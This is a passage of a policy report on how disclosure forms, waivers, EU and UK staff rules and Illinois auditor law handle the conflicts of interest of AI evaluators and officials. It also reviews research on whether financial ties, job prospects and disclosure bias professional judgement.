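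### What the disclosure forms ask

Senior officials file a public financial disclosure report, Form 278e, and many less senior staff file a confidential one, Form 450. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Policies of confidential financial disclosure reporting* (2023), senior officials report publicly so that "every citizen can have confidence" in the government's integrity. People who test models probably file the confidential form more often than the public one, if they have to file at all.

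The instructions in the Office of Government Ethics' *Executive Branch Personnel Public Financial Disclosure Report* show what a new senior official has to declare. None of the parts has a field for a promise not to criticise a company or a duty to keep its secrets:

| Part of Form 278e | What a new official reports | Would the promise appear? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Positions | Jobs, directorships and consulting in this calendar year and the previous two | No, only the job |
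| 2. Own employment assets and income | Equity, pay and expected severance | No, only the asset or payment |
| 3. Employment agreements | Future jobs, leave, continuing payments and benefit plans | Possibly, as a condition of one of these |
| 4. Sources of pay over $5,000 | Employers and clients in this calendar year and the previous two | No, only the source |
| 5. Spouse's employment assets and income | The spouse's employer and equity, but not the salary | No |
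| 6. Other assets | Investments worth more than $1,000 | No |
| 8. Liabilities | Most debts over $10,000 | No |

Part 3, which covers agreements, comes closest to requiring disclosure of non-disparagement and confidentiality terms. But the Code of Federal Regulations limits it to four kinds of agreement: future employment, leave of absence, continued payments from a former employer, and continued participation in a former employer's benefit plan. The Office of Government Ethics' guide to this part, *OGE Form 278e*, has separate entries for more than twenty arrangements, including stock options, severance and split-dollar life insurance, but none for non-disparagement or confidentiality.

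A promise not to criticise an AI company could still be disclosed as a condition of one of the listed agreements. Filers must briefly describe an agreement's terms, so an official still receiving severance from the company might write that the payments depend on keeping that promise. But the guide's model entries describe only the money and benefits, so an official who copied them would leave the promise out in good faith. A new official who received the last payment before filing would not have to list the severance agreement in Part 3.

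A hypothetical researcher leaves OpenAI in March 2023 after signing its exit agreement, sells her equity in 2024, and takes a senior government post in December 2026. Part 1 goes back only to January 2024, so it omits her old job, and she no longer has the equity to report. Her public report could be complete and accurate without mentioning OpenAI, even if the company had never released her from the promise she made in that agreement.

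Another gap is that the instructions exclude the agreements of an official's spouse from Part 3, even though the form shows that the spouse works at an AI company or holds its equity. If the spouse had to stay silent about the company to keep the equity, the public would see the equity but wouldn't know about that condition.

The Code of Federal Regulations lets officials who were consultants leave out a client's name in narrow circumstances, including some in which a written agreement from the start of the work expressly promised to keep the client's identity secret. The official must then state how many names they have left out, so readers would at least know that something was missing. They would not learn even that much about an old non-disparagement agreement.

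Less senior staff report the same four kinds of agreement on Form 450, along with their investments. The *OGE 450 Filer Checklist* from the Commerce Department, NIST's parent department, tells staff to report assets worth more than $1,000 that they, their spouse or a dependent child hold. Anyone can request a copy of a senior official's Form 278e, but under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the public can see a Form 450 only with a federal court order or a right of access under the Privacy Act, which mainly helps people see records about themselves.

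An official can tell the agency's ethics staff about an old promise to an AI company even if no form requires it. OpenAI's exit agreement let signatories give information to government agencies, so telling ethics staff about the agreement probably would not have breached its secrecy clause. The agency could then have assigned the work to somebody else, but the official might still have been unable to tell the public why.

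### Waivers

Section 208 has two kinds of waiver for individuals. The first requires the official to fully disclose the interest to whoever is responsible for their appointment. That person must determine in writing, and in advance, that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the official's work. The second is only for temporary staff on formal advisory committees, and requires the appointing official to certify that the government's need for the person outweighs the potential conflict.

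These tests can give opposite results. For example, one of the few people who understand a new kind of cyberattack might own $3 million of Anthropic shares. That is a lot of money for almost anyone, so the first kind of waiver would be hard to justify. The second could still be available if an advisory committee badly needed the person's knowledge.

The U.S. Code requires agencies to release both kinds of waiver on request, though they can remove information that freedom-of-information law exempts. If a NIST scientist reports some shares on Form 450 and gets a waiver, the public can see the waiver but not the form. However, someone has to know enough to ask for the waiver. The release requirement also doesn't cover authorisations under the impartiality rule, which an official with an old contract and no shares would need.

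### Temporary advisers, secondees and fellows

Governments often borrow AI experts because they can't match the companies' pay. In the United States, many temporary advisers are special government employees, whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. Section 208 applies to them even if they are unpaid. It generally doesn't apply to consultants who are independent contractors, who must instead follow whatever their contracts require.

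Universities and some non-profits, but not private companies, can also lend staff to federal agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. These staff have to obey section 208, which counts the financial interests of an official's employer, so they have to consider their home institution's interests as well as their own. A researcher on loan from a university that wanted a large grant from the agency would have to stay out of the decision on that grant.

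Outside organisations pay many congressional fellows to spend a year or so in a congressional office, where they may draft questions for AI executives or work on bills. Section 208 and the impartiality rule cover the executive branch, so neither applies to these fellows. Congress has its own rules. The Senate, for instance, requires outsiders who work full-time in its offices for more than 90 days in a year to agree in writing to follow its code of conduct. A fellow who used to work at an AI company may therefore shape a law that affects that company without going through the process that a junior NIST employee would face.

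### Two officials

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 as a special government employee. The White House gave him a conflict-of-interest waiver for cryptocurrency that March and another for AI later. According to the first waiver, he and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of investments related to digital assets, including $85 million of his own.

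In November 2025 The New York Times reported that Sacks had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman said the story of a conflict of interest was false. She said he had followed the rules, the Office of Government Ethics had told him to sell some types of AI investment but not others, and the job had cost him money. Sacks also dismissed the report and said his side had rebutted its accusations in detail.

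The figure of 449 is weak evidence of serious conflicts of interest, because many software companies now advertise AI features, and a small stake in one of them is very different from a large stake in a frontier developer. The Times also noted that the public filings gave neither the value of the remaining stakes nor the dates of the sales. Without this information, outsiders couldn't judge whether the remaining stakes were too small to matter, which is what a waiver is supposed to determine.

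Paul Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021, and in April 2024 the US government named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST. When OpenAI's exit agreements became public the next month, people on an online forum asked whether he was still bound by one. That was a fair question about anyone in the post, but the federal rules were badly suited to answering it. His year of recusal from matters involving a former employer would have ended long before, and new officials in 2024 had to list positions only as far back as January 2022.

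Geoffrey Irving faced the same question at Britain's institute. He said he had never signed, but the public learned this only because he chose to reply to an online post.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and its permanent staff are civil servants. The Civil Service Management Code requires them to declare business interests and shareholdings that they could further through their official position, including those of a spouse, partner or child. The department can then tell them to sell. They must also declare any conflict of interest to senior managers, who decide what to do about it.

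The British rule on shares depends on a judgement about whether the official could benefit the shares. An institute employee who tests Anthropic's models has to declare Anthropic shares, and should declare OpenAI shares too, since a finding about one company can affect its rival. An old promise not to criticise OpenAI is not a shareholding, so it comes under the general duty, which has the same weakness as AEF-1's.

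Departments publish the interests of their board members and some information about senior civil servants' paid outside work. They do not routinely publish what an ordinary model tester has declared, and British freedom-of-information law usually protects such personal details from disclosure. Britain's better-known rules on business appointments concern the jobs people take after leaving government, not the interests they hold while working there.

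The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, so the EU's Staff Regulations apply. Article 11 requires candidates to report any actual or potential conflict of interest on a form before the Commission recruits them. Under Article 11a, officials may not deal with a matter in which a personal interest could impair their independence. They also may not keep an interest in a company under the institution's authority if the interest is large enough to have that effect. Similar duties apply to the temporary and contract staff the AI Office relies on for technical work. The Commission can therefore ask about an old contract before the person starts work, which is the best time to ask, but the public does not normally see the answer.

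The EU's scientific panel is a group of experts who advise the AI Office and can alert it to risks from general-purpose models. Article 68 of the AI Act requires them to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and each must publish a declaration of interests. Most American and British officials who test models disclose less to the public. But Article 68 doesn't list what the declaration must contain, so an expert might declare every share and consulting fee and not think to include a promise made on leaving a company years ago.

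### Auditors under state law

Some of the people who check AI companies for the public will soon be private auditors whom the companies hire. Illinois, which passed SB 315 in July 2026, is the only one of the three states with major frontier AI laws to require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor will check each year whether the developer has met its obligations under the Act and assess its internal controls for meeting them.

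Illinois' independence terms for auditors are mainly financial. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that a developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the results. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same terms.

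The Illinois rule is stricter than AEF-1, which would allow a developer to hold some of an evaluator's shares if the evaluator disclosed them. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, for example, it couldn't hire Goodfire as its auditor under the Illinois law. OpenAI apparently could, because the ban, as Latham & Watkins describe it, covers only financial interests between an auditor and the developer that hires it. The state may have to decide before 2028 whether free use of a developer's models, which METR accepts, counts as a financial interest.

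Neither a past job at the developer nor a promise not to criticise it is a financial interest, unless money still depends on the promise. These ties are likely to be common among auditors, because the Act requires an auditor to have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and many people in that field used to work for AI companies. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Act also requires screening for conflicts of interest, which a careful auditor could use to ask about old contracts as well as shares.

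New York and California set no comparable independence terms for auditors, because neither state requires an audit. Their laws require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, which Latham & Watkins call a "self-described policy commitment". A developer could meet that duty by naming an evaluator and explaining what it tested.

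### Which ties each regime captures

In the table, "general duty" means that the person has to recognise the tie as a conflict and report it without a specific question.

| Who | Shares in the company | Past job there | Job talks | Promise not to criticise it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior US official | Reported; recusal unless waived or exempt | Reported for about two years; recusal usually for one | Recusal unless waived | General duty | Form 278e and section 208 waivers, on request |
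| Less senior US official who files Form 450 | Reported; recusal unless waived or exempt | Recusal usually for one year | Recusal unless waived | General duty | Section 208 waivers, on request |
| UK AI Security Institute civil servant | Declared if their post could further the interest | General duty | General duty | General duty | Little, except for senior staff |
| EU AI Office staff | Forbidden if large enough to impair independence | Declared before recruitment if a potential conflict | General duty | Declared before recruitment if a potential conflict | Very little |
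| EU scientific panel member | Must be independent of providers | Must be independent of providers | Must be independent of providers | Not mentioned in Article 68 | Declaration of interests |
| Illinois auditor | Forbidden between the auditor and the developer | Not a financial interest | Not clearly a financial interest | Not a financial interest unless money depends on it | Audit reporting, under the Act's publication rules |

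## Whether financial and career ties bias judgement

Rules that make officials declare shares or avoid dealing with a former employer are based on the assumption that these ties change what people conclude. There are too few AI evaluators, and they have published too little, to test this well. Researchers studying medicine, patents, securities enforcement and auditing have compared thousands of decisions and found that some ties affect judgement much more than others.

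### Company-funded research

The largest body of evidence concerns drug and device companies that pay for studies of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing industry-funded studies with others. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

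In a Cochrane review, industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of the independent studies of a product found that it worked, about 64% of the industry-funded ones would. Industry-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the first estimate as moderate-quality evidence and the second as low-quality. The estimate for harms came from only four papers and was too imprecise to be useful.

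The reviewers found no sign that companies got these results by running worse trials. Industry studies did about as well as others on random assignment, follow-up and selective reporting, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). The reviewers concluded that industry studies have a bias that the standard quality checks can't explain.

That is probably right, but the checks mostly concern how researchers carried out a trial, not which trial they chose to run. A company can compare its drug with a weak alternative and do everything else perfectly. It may also pay mainly for trials of drugs it already has good reason to think will work, in which case part of the gap reflects sensible spending, not bias. The combined figures can't separate these explanations.

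The gap has persisted in recent, highly cited clinical trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone, compared with 80% of trials with mixed funding.

Bias can also enter when researchers interpret their results. Cochrane found that conclusions matched results less often in industry-funded studies than in others (a ratio of 0.83). *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reviewed animal experiments on these cholesterol-lowering drugs. The industry-sponsored studies found smaller effects, yet 18 of the 19 drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the other 28. That difference could just about be chance, but it is a reason to read an AI evaluator's results as well as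 the summary, where the author has the most freedom to interpret them.

### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve a drug. These experts resemble AI evaluators more closely than company-funded researchers do, because they judge a product that somebody else made and tested. Their votes also influence the FDA, whose decision matched the committee's recommendation in 262 of 298 cases between 2010 and 2021, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025).

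*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one committee member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict. The study compared the votes of people with and without ties at the same meeting, leaving out unanimous votes.

People with a tie to any affected company were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as people without one (1.03 to 1.17). Ties to a competitor accounted for most of this (ratio 1.20), which is strange because a competitor would usually prefer the drug to fail. The ratio for ties to the drug's own maker was 0.74, but only 11 meetings were usable and the true ratio could have been anywhere from 0.39 to 1.39. Lurie and colleagues suggested that the FDA might have screened out people with the worst ties to the maker, or that people with any industry tie might generally favour industry.

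They also recalculated the votes without the people who had ties. The outcome did not change at any meeting. The margin in favor of the drug shrank at 31 of 43 meetings, but this is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because removing anyone from a 12–0 vote shrinks the margin.

Excluding people with financial ties can change a committee's decision, though. At a 2005 meeting that the study did not cover, a committee voted on three painkillers. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, while everyone else cast 56% of theirs that way. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three off the market.

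*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 people over 15 years. Experts with a financial interest only in the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting in the maker's favour, compared with experts without ties. For experts with interests in both the maker and its competitors, the odds ratio was 1.16, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. Experts who sat on an advisory board for the maker alone had almost five times the odds of those without ties. If an expert without ties voted in the maker's favour 60% of the time, the figure would be about 69% for an expert with a financial interest only in the maker and 88% for one who sat on an advisory board for the maker alone.

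A tie to one company might matter more than ties to many for several reasons. A consultant with six clients depends less on any one of them. The clients' interests may also partly cancel out, because approving one company's drug can hurt another's sales. Or the two groups may be different kinds of people, with the most sought-after specialists working for many companies and those who believe in a particular drug working only for its maker, which would mean that the tie did not cause the vote.

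A rough calculation from the published significance levels also suggests that the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 could easily be chance. Pham-Kanter found evidence of bias among people with a single tie, but did not show that people with several ties were unbiased.

*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Riskind, 2019) found a weak link between conflicts, as the FDA narrowly defines them, and votes for approval. Under a broader definition, people with conflicts were *less* likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise and other characteristics predicted their votes better than financial ties did. After Congress passed a law that in effect kept people with conflicts off the committees, average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval went up. This result matters for proposals to impose stricter rules on AI evaluators, because AI safety has a much smaller pool of experts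 than medicine.

### Payments after the vote

All these studies counted ties that existed when people voted. In 2018, reporters at the journal Science looked at later payments. They searched federal records for payments made from 2013 to 2016 to 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs approved between 2008 and 2014. Forty of the doctors had received more than $10,000 in later payments or research support from the makers of drugs their panels had backed, or from competitors, and seven had received more than $1 million.

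In 2010, one panel voted seven to one for Brilinta, a drug that prevents blood clots. Jonathan Halperin, a cardiologist who voted for it, later received more than $200,000 in fees and expenses from its maker, AstraZeneca, and from companies with similar drugs. He said the prospect of money had not influenced him, but he shared the concern that expecting it could lead people to act badly.

These figures show that experts could reasonably expect rewards, but not that this changed anyone's vote. Companies want to hire leading cardiologists, and the FDA wants them on its panels, so the same people would get both kinds of work even if every vote were honest. A better test would compare the later earnings of doctors who voted for a drug with those of doctors who voted against it, but a seven-to-one vote has only one doctor on the losing side. Much of the money was research funding, not personal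 income.

The investigation does reveal a problem for disclosure: nobody can declare a payment that has not happened yet. The FDA asked advisers about prospective employers but not about payments they expected.

### Future employers and past ones

Studies of the "revolving door", the movement of staff between regulators and the industries they regulate, come closer to measuring the effect of hoping for a job in the industry. The most convincing, *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018), is about US patent examiners. Many examiners leave after a few years for better-paid jobs at law firms that file patent applications for inventors, and each firm can see which examiner handled each of its applications.

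Tabakovic and Wollmann linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. The patent office assigns applications more or less randomly within each technical unit, so examiners couldn't pick easy cases from firms they liked. The researchers could also compare how the same examiner treated applications from a future employer and from everyone else.

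Patent examiners granted 63% of applications overall. With controls for the examiner and the firm, they were 8.5 percentage points more likely to grant an application from a firm that later hired them. They were also about 5 points more likely to grant applications from other firms in their eventual employer's postal district, where they might also have found work. The favouritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21–27% fewer citations from other patents, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker applications.

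Examiners who later left the patent office also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while those who stayed did not. That finding, like the effect of the job market, is harder to explain if examiners simply thought highly of certain firms, and so both approved their applications and wanted to work there. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this requires an explicit deal.

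*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) found the opposite pattern among lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Those who later joined law firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher on companies, which is evidence against the idea that lawyers go easy on companies to win jobs. When the new firm was at the 75th percentile for specialisation in this defence work rather than the median, damages were 28% higher, and criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were each about 7% more likely.

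The researchers also found some signs of leniency. Among lawyers who later joined specialist firms, the cases of those based in Washington were less likely to lead to criminal proceedings. Damages were lower when the defending firms employed more former SEC lawyers. The data covered only cases in which the SEC had filed charges, so they would omit any case that a lawyer dropped earlier as a favour to the company. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) described the research on whether departing staff weaken the SEC as inconclusive.

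The two results are compatible if employers want different things. A law firm that defends clients against the SEC wants someone who knows how the agency builds a strong case, and a tough record is good evidence of that. A patent firm benefits directly when an examiner approves its application. Another relevant difference is that the patent examiners were making decisions about their own future employers, whereas no SEC lawyer in the sample joined a law firm they had litigated against.

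There is much less evidence that a *past* employer biases people. DeHaan and colleagues had earlier job histories for 195 lawyer-case pairings, and in 141 of them the lawyer had come to the SEC from a private law firm. These lawyers were neither softer nor tougher than the rest. But the sample is small, and the lawyers had worked for firms that defend companies rather than for the accused companies, so the study could have missed a modest loyalty to an old employer.

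Ties to former colleagues may affect judgement more than ties to former employers. The SEC sends companies comment letters that question their public filings. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that companies that used former SEC lawyers to deal with a letter had about 32% lower odds of having to amend the filing than companies that used other lawyers. The result was due to lawyers who had recently left the SEC. Perhaps SEC staff trusted people they knew, though recent leavers would also have the most current knowledge of what satisfies the SEC. Similarly, an AI evaluator might go easier on a company they have never worked for because a friend works there.

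### Bias that people can't detect in themselves

None of this evidence shows whether people knew they were being lenient. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals often don't realise how far conflicts of interest have compromised them, a process they call "moral seduction". Experiments can test this better than voting records because the experimenter decides who has the conflict.

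*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment with 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. The auditors were given five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and the rest read that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second.

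The effect is notable given how weak the prompt was. No real client was involved, no money depended on the answer, and the consent form's title included the words "Auditor independence and bias". All the auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction, so they had good reason to be careful. They were just as lenient when they worked out their own figures before assessing the company's. If the same is true of AI evaluators, asking them to form their own view before they read a company's risk report would not remove the bias.

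In a second experiment, 112 members of the public played buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a fictional company. Agents first gave a public opinion of the company's value, which they had reason to slant towards their client. They then gave the experimenters a private estimate and earned a bonus if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure. The bonus gave agents a reason to drop any deliberate exaggeration, but their private estimates were still slanted towards their clients, which suggests that they had come to believe their public opinions.

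Telling AI evaluators to try harder to be objective is therefore unlikely to help much, since the agents were already paid to be accurate. Other experiments have tested whether declaring a tie makes people more objective.

### How far this applies to AI evaluators

The most worrying tie is a possible job at the company under evaluation. One of METR's evaluators was in job talks with Anthropic while assessing it, which is much the same position as the patent examiners were in. The SEC results offer some reassurance, because AI companies also want to hire people who are good at finding faults, and a sharp public report demonstrates that skill. But the incentive to find faults works best for findings that outsiders can see and judge. It gives an evaluator little reason to pursue an ambiguous result, especially if the company has redacted the evidence.

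By comparison, there is little evidence that past employment alone biases judgement. A past job probably matters mainly because of the ties that remain, such as friends, unsold shares or a contract. These studies offer little support for a rule that treats everyone who has ever worked at OpenAI as equally suspect.

The effect of owning shares is harder to assess. FDA advisers who owned a stake only in the drug's maker were more likely to vote for its drug, according to Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014). But in the early 2000s the FDA automatically excluded advisers with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company. Someone who left an AI company with $2 million in equity has a far larger stake than most of the advisers in these studies could have had, so the studies may understate the risk.

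Pham-Kanter's finding about multiple ties suggests that ties to rival companies could balance out when an evaluator such as Transluce, which receives donations from employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic, judges whose model is safer. They would not balance out when the question is whether frontier models in general are dangerous enough to regulate, because the companies may all prefer the same answer. The FDA advisers who had ties to a competitor still voted for the drug, so a tie to one company may also favour its rivals.

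Most of the measured biases are modest. The patent examiners' favouritism was 8.5 percentage points, and auditors who imagined that the company had hired them still rejected its accounts 71% of the time. So a reader who dismisses everything a tied evaluator writes is probably overcorrecting. But these figures are averages over many decisions, and an AI evaluator may publish only one report on a model. Even a small bias in that report would matter a lot if the model was close to a threshold for stricter safeguards.

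None of these studies measures the effect of a non-disparagement promise. They compare judgements that people delivered, such as votes, grants and audit opinions, while the promise's most likely effect is to keep people from voicing criticism at all. People who hold shares or hope for a job also stand to gain from giving a favourable view, whereas people bound by the promise risk a penalty for criticism. The experiment in the second auditing paper gives some evidence that people who slant what they say in public may come to believe it, but it did not test people who had only kept quiet.

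In May 2024, OpenAI released former staff from non-disparagement agreements. Researchers could test whether the agreements had affected what former staff published about the company by comparing their writing before and after the release, using former staff who never signed as a control group. They would need to know who had signed, which OpenAI has not made public.

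## Laboratory experiments on disclosed conflicts

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In the best-known experiment, advisers exaggerated about twice as much when the people they advised knew about the conflict, and those people earned less money. Some later experiments found the same, but in others disclosure improved the advice, especially when advisers could avoid the conflict or the people they advised could punish them. AI evaluation shares some features with both groups of experiments.

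### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had students estimate the value of jars of coins with help from better-informed advisers. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full procedure and results. The 147 participants were undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University, and the experimenters randomly made each of them an adviser or an estimator. There were six jars, worth between $10.01 and $27.06, and each had its own round:

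1. The advisers examined the jar closely. They knew that it held between $10 and $30.
2. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value.
3. The experimenter shuffled the suggestions and gave one to each estimator, so the pairings changed at random.
4. The estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, then wrote down their own estimates.

Estimators earned $5 if they were within 50 cents of the true value, less for larger errors, and nothing if they were off by more than $5. The advisers' pay varied between three conditions. In the first, advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and a note under the advice disclosed this to the estimator. In the second, advisers earned more the further the estimate was above the true value, up to $5.50, and the estimator didn't know this. In the third, advisers had the same conflicted pay, but a note in large bold type disclosed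 it to the estimator.

After giving their advice, all the advisers made a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate. This let the experimenters compare the advice with what the advisers believed.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
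| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings from the estimate | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a conflict privately thought that the jars held about $17, whether or not the estimator knew about their pay. Their advice averaged $3.32 above their private estimate when the conflict was hidden and $7.10 above it when the conflict was disclosed. Much of this exaggeration must have been deliberate, since the advisers gave numbers that they didn't believe.

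Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00 but raised estimates by only $1.33, so estimators responded to the warning by discounting about two-thirds of the extra exaggeration.

After disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly the jars' true average of $18.16, because people tend to undervalue jars of coins and the inflated advice offset this. But estimators were paid for their own accuracy, not the group's. Some discounted the advice far too much and others far too little, so the typical error grew by $1.55 and estimators earned about a fifth less. Advisers benefited from these errors because they gained from every estimate that was too high and lost nothing more if an estimate was much too low.

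The increase in the estimators' errors was statistically significant, but the changes in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.052 for estimators and 0.07 for advisers). Cain also recalculated the results as if each jar had been worth what advisers without a conflict estimated. This removed the effect of undervaluing the coins, and both changes in earnings became significant.

A second experiment in the dissertation avoided the problem by using a task that people were better at. In it, 261 people estimated or advised on the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers with a disclosed conflict had to write out the disclosure by hand. Their advice was about $52,000 above their private estimates, compared with $31,000 when the conflict was hidden. Estimators took off about $26,000 when the conflict was disclosed and $11,000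 when it was hidden.

Disclosure increased the reader's correction *d* but increased the bias *b* by more, so the gap between them grew from about $20,000 to $26,000. Estimators earned over a third less per house with disclosure, $0.87 instead of $1.37, and this time the loss was statistically significant. Advisers earned more, $2.98 instead of $2.67, but that difference could have been chance.

Readers may correct too little because a number is hard to forget, even when they know they should ignore it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the person suggesting the answer wanted a high or a low estimate. Others read only that the source "may have been trying" to influence them. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and none of the warnings made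 a significant difference. If METR reports that a company's progress has doubled in speed, a reader who learns that one of the authors owns shares in the company will probably still use that figure as the starting point for their own estimate.

### Why disclosure made advisers exaggerate more

Cain and his co-authors proposed two explanations. In moral licensing, advisers feel freer to give biased advice because the audience has been warned. In strategic exaggeration, advisers inflate their advice to offset the discount they expect the audience to apply. For example, an adviser who expects people to take 20% off a number can add 25% first, which leaves them with the number the adviser wanted.

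The coin-jar results fit either explanation. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined the two mechanisms in their first two studies and presented both as ways disclosure can make advice more biased. In one of the experiments, advisers rated how ethical it was to deliberately give a number outside a range that contained the true number of jelly beans in a jar. Such ratings can help isolate moral licensing, because whether someone finds a lie acceptable is separate from how large a lie would pay best.

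The distinction between strategic exaggeration and moral licensing matters for AI evaluators because their bias is often unintended. To exaggerate strategically, an evaluator must know which way they want to push the reader, so someone who sincerely believes that their shares don't affect them has no reason to do it. Moral licensing can occur without that intention. An evaluator who has disclosed a friendship with the developer's staff might check an ambiguous result less carefully because they have already told readers to be on their guard.

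The 2011 paper also reports that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice and the experimenters explicitly contrasted the two. Readers of AI evaluations can seldom make such a comparison, because two evaluators rarely examine the same question about the same model at the same time. OpenAI's four embedded assessors, for instance, are mostly studying different things.

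### Pressure to follow advice that people distrust

Disclosure can harm the audience even when the advice stays much the same. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), members of the public chose between two lotteries after hearing from an adviser. Lottery A had better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Some advisers would get to play a lottery themselves only if the chooser picked B. Choosers could see all the prizes, so they did not need the advice.

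In the first experiment, 42% of people with a conflicted adviser picked the worse lottery, B, when they didn't know about the conflict, compared with 76% when the adviser disclosed it. Among people whose adviser recommended B, disclosure lowered trust from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale, but it also made them feel more pressure to help the adviser and less comfortable refusing. Sah and her colleagues compared this to meeting a beggar in the street. Telling someone that you gain if they pick B can come across as asking them to pick it.

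The prizes were small, so choosers lost little by giving in. In a second experiment the top prize was a $50 voucher, and the effect was, if anything, larger. Disclosure raised the share of choosers who picked B from 30% to 75%.

The pressure depended on who disclosed the conflict, whether the adviser knew about the disclosure, and whether the adviser was present. When choosers learned of the conflict from the experimenters and the adviser didn't know that they knew, 43% picked B. If the adviser did know, 60% picked B, and if the adviser disclosed it personally, 77% did. In another experiment, 71% of choosers picked B in front of an adviser who had disclosed a conflict, but only 41% stuck with B when the adviser had left and they could change their minds. Privacy didn't remove the effect, since 42% of the people who made their only choice in private picked B after a disclosure, compared with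 12% without one.

These experiments also produced some evidence of moral licensing. If a chooser picked B, the adviser could then privately choose either lottery for themselves. In the first experiment, 62% of advisers who had disclosed their conflict and successfully recommended B took the better lottery, A, compared with 33% of those who had kept the conflict hidden. The advisers who had not disclosed may have been trying to persuade themselves that B was a good choice. The private choice couldn't influence the chooser, so strategic exaggeration doesn't explain the difference. But the difference was smaller in the second experiment and could have been due to chance. Disclosure also did not significantly change what advisers recommended in either experiment.

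Most people who read an AI evaluation never meet its authors and judge it in private, so few would accept its findings just to please an evaluator with shares in the company. Officials who work with an evaluator every week are in a more awkward position, because questioning the evaluator's findings after a disclosure could look like an accusation. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2019), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, found that people worry about seeming to accuse someone in this way whether the disclosure is voluntary or compulsory, and whether the conflict is large or small. They worried less when an outside source disclosed the conflict. An official might therefore find it easier to act on a tie listed in a public register than on one that the evaluator mentions at the start of a meeting.

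### Advisers who could refuse the conflict

In all these experiments, advisers could not avoid their conflicts of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested what happened when advisers could choose whether to have one.

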